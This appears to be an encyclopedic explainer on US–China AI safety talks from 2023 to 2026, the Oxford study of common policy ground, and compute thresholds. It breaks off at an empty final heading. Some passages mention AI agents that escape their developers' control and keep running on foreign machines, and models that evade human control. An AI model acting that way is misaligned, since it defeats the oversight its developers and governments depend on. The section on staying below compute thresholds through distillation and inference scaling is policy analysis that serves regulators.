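# US–China dialogue on AI safety: compute thresholds, model registration, risk evaluation and other topics for cooperation

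## What is the US–China dialogue on AI safety?

The US–China dialogue on AI safety is a loose name for talks between Americans and Chinese about how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. The two countries build most of the world's strongest AI systems and compete hard over them. Since 2023 their governments have said several times, in several forums, that they share some of the risks. In September 2026 they agreed to hold an official dialogue on AI and to open a direct line for reporting serious AI incidents to each other. They have said much less about what the dialogue should cover.

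Diplomats classify such talks by who takes part. In a Track I dialogue, officials meet officials, and what they agree can commit their governments. In a Track II dialogue, the participants are scholars, scientists, former officials or company staff. They cannot make binding commitments, so they can try out ideas that a serving official could not raise without seeming to make an offer. A recent unofficial dialogue on the digital economy produced the *DE2025 Consensus Agreement* (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2025). The American and Chinese participants agreed that AI poses systemic risks that no single country can address alone. Their governments were holding no formal talks on AI risks at the time.

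Most of the discussion concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Because the same model can write software, explain chemistry and carry out long tasks on a computer, its developer cannot predict every harmful use from the intended ones. Some models are open-weight, which means that anyone can download their parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and run them. The developer cannot take back downloaded copies or force an update on them. A company that keeps the parameters on its own machines can still refuse a customer or fix a fault. The leading American companies mostly keep their best models closed, while Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have released many of theirs openly.

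### Why one country's AI failure can harm the other

Misuse is the clearest case. If a model can give a small group real help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, the group and its victims may both be outside the developer's country. If the model is open-weight, the developer's government can do little after release, because copies are already abroad and users can remove the safety training by training the model further. A closed model is easier to police unless someone steals it.

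Accidents can also cross borders. AI agents, which are models that act on computers and networks with little supervision, might escape their developer's control and keep operating on machines in another country. The two sides hoped to reach a common view on the main risks, including runaway agents, according to *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), a Sing Tao Daily report on the plans for the November talks.

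The danger of misreading an incident is probably the strongest reason for a direct line between the two governments. If software running on Chinese servers disables an American hospital network, officials in Washington have to decide, probably within hours, whether Beijing ordered it. The cause could be a criminal, a faulty AI agent or a military unit, and the three might look alike from the outside. Because both countries have nuclear weapons, a wrong guess could do more damage than the incident itself. Officials in Beijing would face the same problem if the software were running on American servers, whether or not either government trusts the other's intentions.

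MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, arrive at a similar list: cybersecurity threats, weapons-related misuse and reliability failures. They want the official talks limited to a modest exchange of good practice on these technical matters, without negotiation. Their caution is reasonable, because shared exposure to these risks gives the two governments a reason to talk but does not determine which rule either should adopt or who should bear the burden of it.

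### The official record from 2023 to 2024

Both governments had AI policies long before they discussed AI with each other. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* traces US policy to a 2016 White House report on preparing for AI, and Chinese policy to the State Council's 2017 development plan, which aimed to develop AI rapidly while avoiding social, economic and political risks.

The United States and China made their first shared statement on the dangers of frontier models in the Bletchley Declaration of 1 November 2023. They were among 28 countries that signed it, along with the European Union, at a summit of governments and companies that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether intentionally or by accident, and that countries should address these risks together, but they took on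 no specific obligations.

Two weeks later President Biden and President Xi met in California and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Expectations for the meeting had been modest, and Huang, Kardon and Sheehan (2023), in *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting*, counted AI among the areas with a welcome outcome. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, an American-drafted resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, with China among its more than 120 co-sponsors. In July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Neither resolution is binding, but they show that each government would endorse the other's wording when the subject was general enough.

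The talks that Biden and Xi had promised took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation came from the National Security Council and the State Department, and a Foreign Ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese one. Afterwards the Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement, and no second meeting followed.

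MacCarthy and Schonander link the stall in Geneva to who was in the delegations, and they advise both governments to pair senior officials with technical experts. This can only be part of the explanation, because a Chinese delegation full of engineers would still have had instructions to complain about chip controls.

Biden and Xi went further than their officials had when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirming that humans, and not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was in one sense an easy promise to make, since neither government was known to be planning to hand that decision to a machine. It also didn't cover AI in early-warning systems, AI that recommends targets, or any conventional weapons. Still, it set a specific limit on one decision, which the Bletchley signatories had not done.

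### The dialogue restarts in 2026

Biden left office in January 2025, and official talks on AI resumed only under his successor, Donald Trump. In early May 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the two governments were considering an official AI dialogue under Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, as Fudan University researchers noted. Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, where he and Xi agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). On 19 May, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson confirmed that the leaders had also agreed to intergovernmental talks on AI, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

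The two sides described the purpose differently from the start. Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals, according to Malay Mail (2026). In the same report, Sun Chenghao, a senior fellow at Tsinghua University, expected a wider agenda than in 2024, possibly including AI's effect on youth employment. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, noted in its newsletter *AI Safety in China* that the official Chinese announcement gave no details on scope. The newsletter also quoted the Chinese ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, who had called for a "race to the top" on safety and for checking the brakes before setting off.

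In Bessent's version, the danger comes from outsiders, and each government mainly has to guard the models its companies have built. Xie's version extends to what the companies themselves do before they launch a model.

The first session took place on the weekend of 19 and 20 September 2026, during trade talks in New York. Bessent led the US side, and Vice Premier He Lifeng, China's lead official on trade with the United States, led the Chinese side. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a Commerce Ministry spokesperson described it as the first dialogue on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism. It was the first only under that mechanism, because the two countries had held AI talks in Geneva more than two years earlier. In New York, the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to *US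 and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

Putting AI under the trade talks assigns it to officials who meet often, have direct access to their leaders and already have a working relationship, all of which the Geneva talks lacked. But a dispute over tariffs could now stop the AI talks as well. It is also unclear how many people in trade delegations know how to test a model.

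### Two versions of the September agreement

Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days, from 23 to 25 September. The White House then published its account of the results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese State Council released its own on 26 September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) printed the two AI passages together. They match almost sentence for sentence, which suggests that negotiators worked from one draft.

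| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | "established" | agreement "on the establishment" |
| Purpose | to exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Direct line | a bilateral channel for SI incidents | a bilateral channel for AI incidents |

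The American "SI Dialogue" and the Chinese "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" are the same talks, since the sentences surrounding the two names are the same. In AI research, "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than any human, but the White House uses "super intelligence" for AI in general because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House said that both sides had agreed to the new term. There is little evidence that China has adopted it. The State Council wrote "AI" throughout, as did the state news agency in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

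The difference between "by November" and "in November" may just be a drafting slip. But both governments wrote of the *next* exchange, so they evidently counted the New York session as the first.

Both texts leave larger gaps. Neither government defined an incident, and Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which events would be serious enough for the channel, or what one side would have to tell the other. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed on a separate memorandum about crisis communications between their armed forces. In that report, Wang Zichen of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization interpreted the emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make the calmer relationship outlast the warmth between the two leaders. He may be right, but the AI part of that effort consisted of three sentences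 in September.

American officials also soon stressed the dialogue's limits. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, as writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump said around the summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

### What each side wanted to discuss in November

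Bessent gave the fullest American account of the agenda in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York on 10 November 2026. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) carried the main passages. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Beyond the incident channel, he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He added that nobody should have illusions about the differences between the countries.

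The item on testing is the most notable. In May, Bessent had talked about keeping models out of the wrong hands, but six months later he proposed comparing what developers do before a launch, which is close to what Xie had asked for in his remark about brakes. Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reports that Xie was at the same dinner and called for more cooperation in trade, technology and culture.

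No Chinese official set out a comparable list in public, but a state-media account came near to it. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, drew on conversations with people close to the Chinese negotiators. It named three directions for the November round:

1. Agree on how to classify and grade AI risks, including what counts as a "major" risk and which model behavior amounts to a serious loss of control.
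2. Fix the rules for reporting incidents: which events, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a government fails to report.
3. Place AI governance in a broader framework, with full Chinese participation and a hearing for more countries.

The lists overlap on incidents, where the Chinese commentary goes further by including deadlines and consequences. Grading risks and testing models also complement each other, because two laboratories cannot usefully compare test results until they agree on what result would be alarming. The last Chinese item, a wider framework with more countries, is roughly what Kratsios objected to as drift. It is hard to judge how much weight Yuyuan Tantian's list deserves, since an account of this kind can propose an idea without committing the government to it.

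### The Shenzhen meeting and the November round

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely against the security risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In the same report, Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence, the term he used where Xi said AI. They differed more sharply on regulation, which Trump warned could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

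After returning home, Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If both governments keep to this, it goes well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. Bessent is the only source for the agreement so far. Xinhua's account of the meeting reported Xi's general appeal for human control but no agreement about the military. "Involved" is also vague, since it covers a commander who approves each strike and perhaps one who only switches a system on.

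It is unconfirmed whether the official round due in November took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may count conversations there as the round. Xinhua, however, described no separate session on AI. On 24 November, five days after the leaders met, Gilad Abiri still wrote that the next dialogue was set for November, in a Caixin commentary on what the two countries should discuss next, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

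Abiri called the September agreement a good first step. He argued that the natural next topic is what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system, because an incident channel is used only after something has gone wrong.

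## How did researchers look for common ground between the two countries?

Abiri's proposal was one expert's judgement of what should come next. Almost two years earlier, Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025) had taken a more systematic approach in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*. They compared what governments, companies and standards bodies in both countries had written about AI, reasoning that talks are more likely to succeed where the two sides already describe a problem in similar terms. The Oxford Martin School published the work in January 2025, and the team presented a version of it at a computing conference in Athens that June.

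### The documents and the coding

The researchers gathered 44 documents in April 2024 and extracted 430 passages about the risks of AI or ways to govern it.

| Who wrote the documents | Chinese documents | Chinese passages | American documents | American passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 13 | 115 | 3 | 22 |
| Communist Party bodies | 3 | 25 | – | – |
| Government (executive) | 11 | 57 | 9 | 161 |
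| Legislature | – | – | 1 | 2 |
| Others | 3 | 44 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 30 | 241 | 14 | 189 |

The researchers then sorted the passages by topic, using categories adapted from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies at Georgetown University. Some categories are risks, such as poor reliability, and others are ways of governing AI, such as external auditing.

For each category, the team compared the American and Chinese passages and rated their overlap as strong, moderate or weak. Overlap was strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if the two sides partly agreed but raised the idea in importantly different ways, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or priorities. The team used no numerical cut-off, so each rating is a judgement based on the quoted passages.

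### The ratings

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Limited transparency to users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; convening stakeholders |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; models that are hard to interpret or explain; bias and discrimination; poor cybersecurity; lack of robustness | Model evaluations; adversarial testing; licensing and registration; external auditing; watermarking |
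| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; information disclosure; input controls; liability; pilots and testbeds |

Most of the items in the strong row are uncontroversial. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a reliable system as one that performs as required without failure. China's industry ministry and CAICT, a research institute linked to it, use the word in much the same way. "Convening" means bringing companies, academics and officials together to give advice. The two governments do agree on these points, probably in part because agreeing requires them to give up so little.

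The moderate row is more mixed, with gaps of very different sizes. On bias, officials and companies in both countries worry about discrimination by race, sex and religion. The main difference is that a test written in one country may miss prejudices found in the other. American authors were more hopeful that interpretability (whether people can work out why a model produced a given output) could become a governance tool, while Chinese authors tended to describe an inherent problem with the technology.

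The gap on dangerous capabilities is wider. American policy treated help with chemical or biological weapons as a national security matter, and focused on how much a model adds to what a person could already find on the internet. CAICT tested models for answers about hazardous chemicals, but as one of more than 20 items, and grouped them with gambling and pornography under illegal content. TC260, the Chinese committee that writes national cybersecurity standards, mentioned AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 text but dropped the reference from a later draft. Siddiqui and colleagues also found limited Chinese recognition of mass persuasion as a dangerous capability, and only some evidence of Chinese concern about models that copy themselves or evade human control.

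Both sides wanted models tested before and after release, using standard methods. They differed on what to test for, and the Americans focused more on weapons and cyberattacks, but the researchers saw the two sides' lists of risks becoming more similar.

### What the labels hide

Model evaluations rate moderate for common ground, while risk assessments rate weak. The two activities are different. An evaluation tests what a model can do, whereas a risk assessment uses test results and other information to judge how likely and how severe the harms from a system are. An American and a Chinese laboratory could run the same chemistry test, get the same score and still disagree about whether the score is a cause for concern.

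"Licensing and registration" has the opposite problem because it combines two duties that differ greatly in practice. Registration requires a developer to notify a regulator formally, while licensing requires it to wait for approval. A negotiator can't tell from a moderate rating for the pair which of the two the countries have in common.

Overlap between the two countries was weak on input controls, the category that covers restrictions on what goes into a model, including limits on computing resources. That rating is a poor guide to whether they could discuss compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) above which a developer or model falls under extra duties. A threshold doesn't have to limit compute. A government can use one simply to decide which developers must register or run tests, and overlap on those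 duties was moderate. The team recommended thresholds as a subject for discussion despite the weak rating for input controls.

### Who should discuss what

The team matched topics to hosts, and left out subjects that they judged too sensitive or too closely tied to existing disputes. They made four recommendations:

1. The two governments should use their official talks for national security matters, such as evaluating models for dangerous capabilities and keeping those capabilities from non-state actors.
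2. Governments and companies should discuss technical standards for reliability, robustness and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), either in existing bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization or in new ones.
3. International industry groups should bring in Chinese companies, or set up separate talks with them, particularly on content provenance, meaning ways to trace where a text or image came from.
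4. Track II dialogues should take the newer approaches to governance. Compute thresholds and registration belong here, as subjects for lawyers from the two countries.

The division makes sense. Lawyers can compare two registration rules from published texts, without access to any models. A test for weapons knowledge involves information that governments will want to control, so officials will eventually have to take part.

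Bessent raised both subjects on the government list in his 2026 remarks about the dialogue, which gives the study some support, although nothing indicates that his staff had read it. The rest of the 2026 agenda matches the study less closely. The incident channel, the most concrete agreement the governments reached in September, has no category of its own in the taxonomy. The first item on Yuyuan Tantian's list, a common way to grade risks, is closest to risk assessments, where the overlap was weak. Neither Bessent nor Yuyuan Tantian mentioned transparency to users or reliability, the two risks with strong overlap.

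### How far to trust the ratings

Siddiqui and colleagues gave no formal measure of agreement between coders. In studies of this kind, two people commonly code the same passages separately and calculate how often they match, to show roughly whether they understand the categories the same way. Without that figure, it is hard to know whether another team would also have called registration moderate and risk assessments weak.

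The sample is also lopsided. The executive branch supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, or 85 percent. Companies supplied nearly half of the Chinese passages, and party and government bodies together only about a third, because Chinese companies publish long white papers that cover many topics. On many topics, the comparison is therefore largely between American officials and Chinese companies, so some of the differences may be between regulators and businesses rather than between the two countries. Some of the Chinese evidence also comes from draft AI laws that legal scholars wrote on their own initiative and that had no legal force.

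Much of the American material came from Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Biden left office and Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the day the Oxford paper was published. The ratings on the American side therefore described the previous administration's policy.

Some of that policy has returned in another form. In June 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers would give the government up to 30 days of access to the most advanced models before release. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes commentary republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), includes the order among its examples. So the moderate rating for evaluations may still be about right, but a reader has to check each American entry against current policy before relying on it.

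A more basic limit, which the researchers acknowledged, is that overlap does not show how valuable a topic is. Two governments can agree on something because it is trivial, and a misunderstanding may do the most harm on a subject they sharply disagree on.

Other researchers have chosen topics by different tests. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Topics for Track IIs* looks for topics that participants in unofficial talks could discuss without giving away sensitive information. It names two dangers: spreading knowledge of how to build systems with more offensive or dual-use capabilities, and accidentally revealing what one's own systems can do. Dangerous-capability evaluations probably do worse on this test than on overlap, since the details of a good test for weapons-related capabilities are themselves sensitive. In a poll for ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, former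 negotiators rated topics by their chances of success in official talks.

### What experts said in public

In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected statements by individual experts and officials, along with some official texts. They looked only at the most extreme risks, such as AI that escapes human control or helps someone build weapons of mass destruction. For China, they first searched for the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental tasks), then added keywords they came across, such as "existential risk" and "alignment". Durgin, who is fluent in Chinese, translated statements that had no English version. For the United States, they favoured statements by policymakers and testimony to Congress.

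Researchers found similar fears in both countries. Scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion, in which AI develops at runaway speed, would by default end in catastrophe. Ya-Qin Zhang, who directs an AI institute at Tsinghua University, compared AI with nuclear technology and thought it might have been best never to discover uranium. In the United States, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei told a Senate committee that highly autonomous systems could be misused or "simply make catastrophic mistakes". Representative Beyer argued that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too large to ignore.

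The two countries had differences too. Chinese standards-setters also worried about AI output that violates "core Socialist values", a concern with no American counterpart. American officials were building an international network of AI safety institutes, which China had not joined.

The collection cannot show how common any of these views were. As Wasil and Durgin acknowledge, their search was unsystematic and covered only statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so an official who dismissed the subject entirely would not appear. Yoshua Bengio, one of the main voices on the American side, works in Montreal and counts as American only because he testified to the Senate.

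Chinese scientists readily raised the risk of losing control of AI, but Siddiqui and colleagues found only scattered references to it in Chinese policy and company documents from about the same period. So in 2024, some senior Chinese scientists had gone well beyond what their government and companies had put in writing. That would help explain why scientists from the two countries could sign joint warnings about AI while their governments kept to general language.

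### Later comparisons

Chinese official documents have since moved some way toward the scientists. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, reviewed what both countries had added:

- In September 2024 TC260 published an AI Safety Governance Framework that covers weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human control. Its 2025 update made "prevent loss of control" a governing principle.
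- In February 2025 a new national emergency plan put AI security incidents on the same list as earthquakes and infectious diseases.
- In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI proposed a framework for developers, with danger thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control.
- California in September 2025 and New York that December enacted laws that oblige large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

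Zhang and colleagues saw "emerging global convergence" in this. Based on what officials and leading institutes have put in writing, dangerous capabilities now deserve a higher rating than they got from the 2024 documents. But the same review cites a Concordia AI survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results from their risk evaluations. Eight of the twenty companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks had not done so, including all three Chinese signatories, and the TC260 framework is not binding. Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to require such frameworks, so a finding of convergence helps their case.

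The American additions come from states, so an update of the ratings would miss them if its sample, like the first one, consisted mainly of federal executive documents. There may also be more agreement in local policy. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Beyond the AI Cold War*, which summarizes a multi-level comparison of Chinese and American AI policy, describes cities and regions in both countries reaching similar answers to similar problems. Cities rarely regulate frontier models, though, so these similarities are of limited help for talks about weapons or loss of control.

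The commentary from GCSP claims the most agreement. It lists four risks that "nobody disputes" (cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems beyond their operators' control) and describes a growing consensus on compute thresholds, testing before release and incident reporting. If that were right, agreement on input controls would now rate higher than weak, and Chinese concern about persuasion would have grown greatly since 2024. The evidence doesn't fully support the claim. The American support for a compute threshold, for example, is a discussion draft of a bill. The commentary also promotes a report by the Strategic Foresight Group that calls for a global compact on extreme risks, and it gathers examples of agreement without a similar search for disagreement. Nobody seems to have repeated the original coding on newer documents, which would be the obvious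 way to settle the matter.

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, doubt that shared words are evidence of agreement in the first place. They took official American, Chinese and EU texts from 2023 to 2025, moved a window of 15 words through them, and recorded which terms fell inside the same window. They scored each pair of terms $x$ and $y$ by normalised pointwise mutual information,

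$$\frac{\ln\dfrac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}}{-\ln p(x,y)},$$

where $p(x)$ is the share of windows that contain $x$ and $p(x,y)$ is the share that contain both. A score of 0 means that the terms meet as often as chance would predict, and 1 means that they always appear together.

In the American texts, the terms closest to "safety" were "robustness" (0.38) and "reliability" (0.34). In the Chinese texts, the terms closest to *anquan*, which means both safety and security, were "stability" (0.24) and "evaluation" (0.23). Guo and Zhang conclude that American officials treat safety as an engineering property, while Chinese officials treat it as a matter of social order. In their view, the two governments are regulating different things under the same name, and no technical adjustment can align the rules.

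The American half of this finding seems to rest on very little evidence. By the published counts, "robustness" and "reliability" each fall in just 15 windows of the American texts. If the window advances one word at a time, every use of a word falls in 15 windows, so each word was probably used only once. Their scores, the two highest for the American texts, may well come from one list in one document. The evidence for the Chinese half is a little stronger, since "stability" falls in 135 windows, or about nine uses.

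CAICT's decision to group hazardous chemicals with gambling and pornography supports Guo and Zhang's point, since it shows one subject falling under two different systems of regulation. But Guo and Zhang go too far in their conclusion, because specialists from the two countries could compare findings on whether a model gives correct instructions for making a nerve agent without sharing a general theory of safety. The terms closest to *anquan* also include "grading" and "filing", which are procedures an American regulator would recognise. Discussion would be harder after a model failed the test, because one government might see a threat to national security and the other a breach of its content rules.

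## Could the two countries discuss compute thresholds?

A compute threshold avoids the translation problem that Guo and Zhang found with the word "safety", because $10^{26}$ operations is the same quantity in English and Chinese. It also lets regulators act before there is a model to test. A developer has to arrange the chips for a large training run well in advance and can estimate how much computing the run will take, so regulators can prepare while the model is still in training.

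*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) gives four reasons for using compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities: regulators can measure it, they can detect it, suppliers can deny it to particular buyers, and few companies make the chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that frontier developers cannot do without it. Most of these reasons explain why compute is convenient to regulate. Its link to danger is looser. Larger training runs have usually produced more capable models, which can do more harm.

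### Estimating training compute

For most language models, a rule of thumb gives the training compute $C$ in FLOP:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $N$ is the number of active parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). Many recent models use only some of their parameters on any one token, and $N$ counts only those. The factor of 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about 2 (one multiplication and one addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about 4 more.

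DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them per token. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. So

$$C \approx 6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP},$$

which is about thirty times below $10^{26}$. Kimi K2, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, comes out slightly lower, at about $3.0 \times 10^{24}$, from the company's figures of 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens. Both models are more than a year old, and the best Chinese models of late 2026 may have used a good deal more.

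The formula leaves out abandoned runs, small experiments and the computing a developer uses to generate training data. A regulator can get a second estimate from the hardware. If a chip can perform $10^{15}$ operations per second and training uses 40 percent of that capacity, a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP needs about 29,000 chips for 100 days, and a run of $10^{25}$ needs about 2,900. The larger run takes a big data centre, which is hard to hide, while many more companies could manage the smaller one.

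### The figures in law

Lawmakers have mostly settled on $10^{25}$ in Europe and $10^{26}$ in the United States.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 US executive order | $10^{26}$, or $10^{23}$ for models trained on biological sequence data | Rescinded in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ | In force |
| California (SB 53) | $10^{26}$ | In force since 1 January 2026 |
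| New York (RAISE Act) | $10^{26}$ | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois (Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act) | $10^{26}$ | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with many duties from 2028 |
| Draft laws by Chinese scholars | A level of compute or capability | No legal force |

The 2023 order required developers above its thresholds to notify the government and report on their models. It set the threshold for biological models a thousand times lower, presumably because even a small model specialised in genetic sequences could be dangerous. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model above $10^{25}$ poses a systemic risk. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) calls this the most concrete existing threshold regime.

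California counts all the compute that goes into a model, including later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The law is meant to prevent catastrophes, which Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as including death or serious injury to 50 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* notes that the law also sets a revenue threshold of $500 million a year, and that the compute and revenue tests together cover very few developers.

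The other two states largely copied California. New York's bill originally added a second condition, that the training compute had cost more than $100 million, but the final version uses California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws now amount to a national standard in practice. Congress could still undo that, and in June two House members published a bipartisan draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

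In China, compute thresholds appear only in drafts. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the Oxford study, describes proposals from legal scholars and industry that would require registration or a licence depending on a model's compute or capability, and on its possible effect on national security or the economy. The paper cites no figure from these drafts.

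Neither national government currently uses a compute threshold to place safety duties on its own developers. Bessent could not offer to change California's threshold, and He Lifeng has no Chinese threshold to compare with it. State officials, company lawyers, European regulators and the Chinese scholars who wrote the drafts do have thresholds to compare, which is a practical reason to start in Track II, as the Oxford team recommended.

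### How a dangerous model could stay under the line

Researchers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this as the most widely discussed structural threat to rules based on compute. It quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who considers fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". If a model trained with $10^{26}$ FLOP can do something dangerous today, a model trained with far less may be able to do it in a few years, and a threshold fixed at $10^{26}$ FLOP would not cover it.

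Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, can have the same effect much sooner. The smaller model picks up much of the larger one's ability without its developer having to repeat the original training run. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute of the original training, according to the same work. California's counting method keeps a fine-tuned copy of a large model above the threshold, but it probably doesn't cover a distilled model whose own training was small.

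One reply is that somebody had to train the larger model, so a regulator already knows about it. That works within one country, but if a Chinese company distils an American model, the larger model's compute is counted in the United States and the new capability appears in China. American critics already complain about distillation by Chinese companies, so a discussion of how to count compute could quickly turn into that dispute.

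Compute used after training is probably the most serious gap in the thresholds. A model can now reason at length before it answers, or try many answers and pick the best. Ansari suggests that an ability that takes $10^{26}$ FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only $10^{24}$ in one that can use more compute on each question. None of the threshold regimes in Ansari's survey accounts for this. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that it could make the whole threshold approach unworkable, but also notes that many of the techniques available in early 2025 stopped helping beyond a certain point.

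The same work suggests fixing this by keeping the threshold at $10^{26}$ and adding a lower one, for example at $10^{24}$, for models with further training that lets them benefit from long reasoning. This would matter to Chinese developers. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on DeepSeek-V3, so the lower threshold would cover R1 even though it is far below the higher one.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) proposes instead converting the extra computing per answer into an equivalent amount of training and adding it to the total. In its example, a thousandfold increase in computing per answer counts as roughly a hundredfold increase in training. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's total would be about $3.3 \times 10^{26}$ operations, above the American threshold. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can decide how long to run it, so the developer could not know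 the total at release.

According to the same paper, evasion by this route makes every answer more expensive. This is a real deterrent for a company with millions of customers, but it matters much less to a government or a terrorist group that needs one good answer.

Ansari seems right to conclude that a compute threshold is useful for deciding which models to examine more closely but cannot establish which ones are dangerous. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold runs some unnecessary tests, while the regulator needs another way to find dangerous models below it. The California legislature acknowledged this limit in SB 53. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025) records the legislature's finding that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may also pose catastrophic risks in future.

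### One number for two unequal countries

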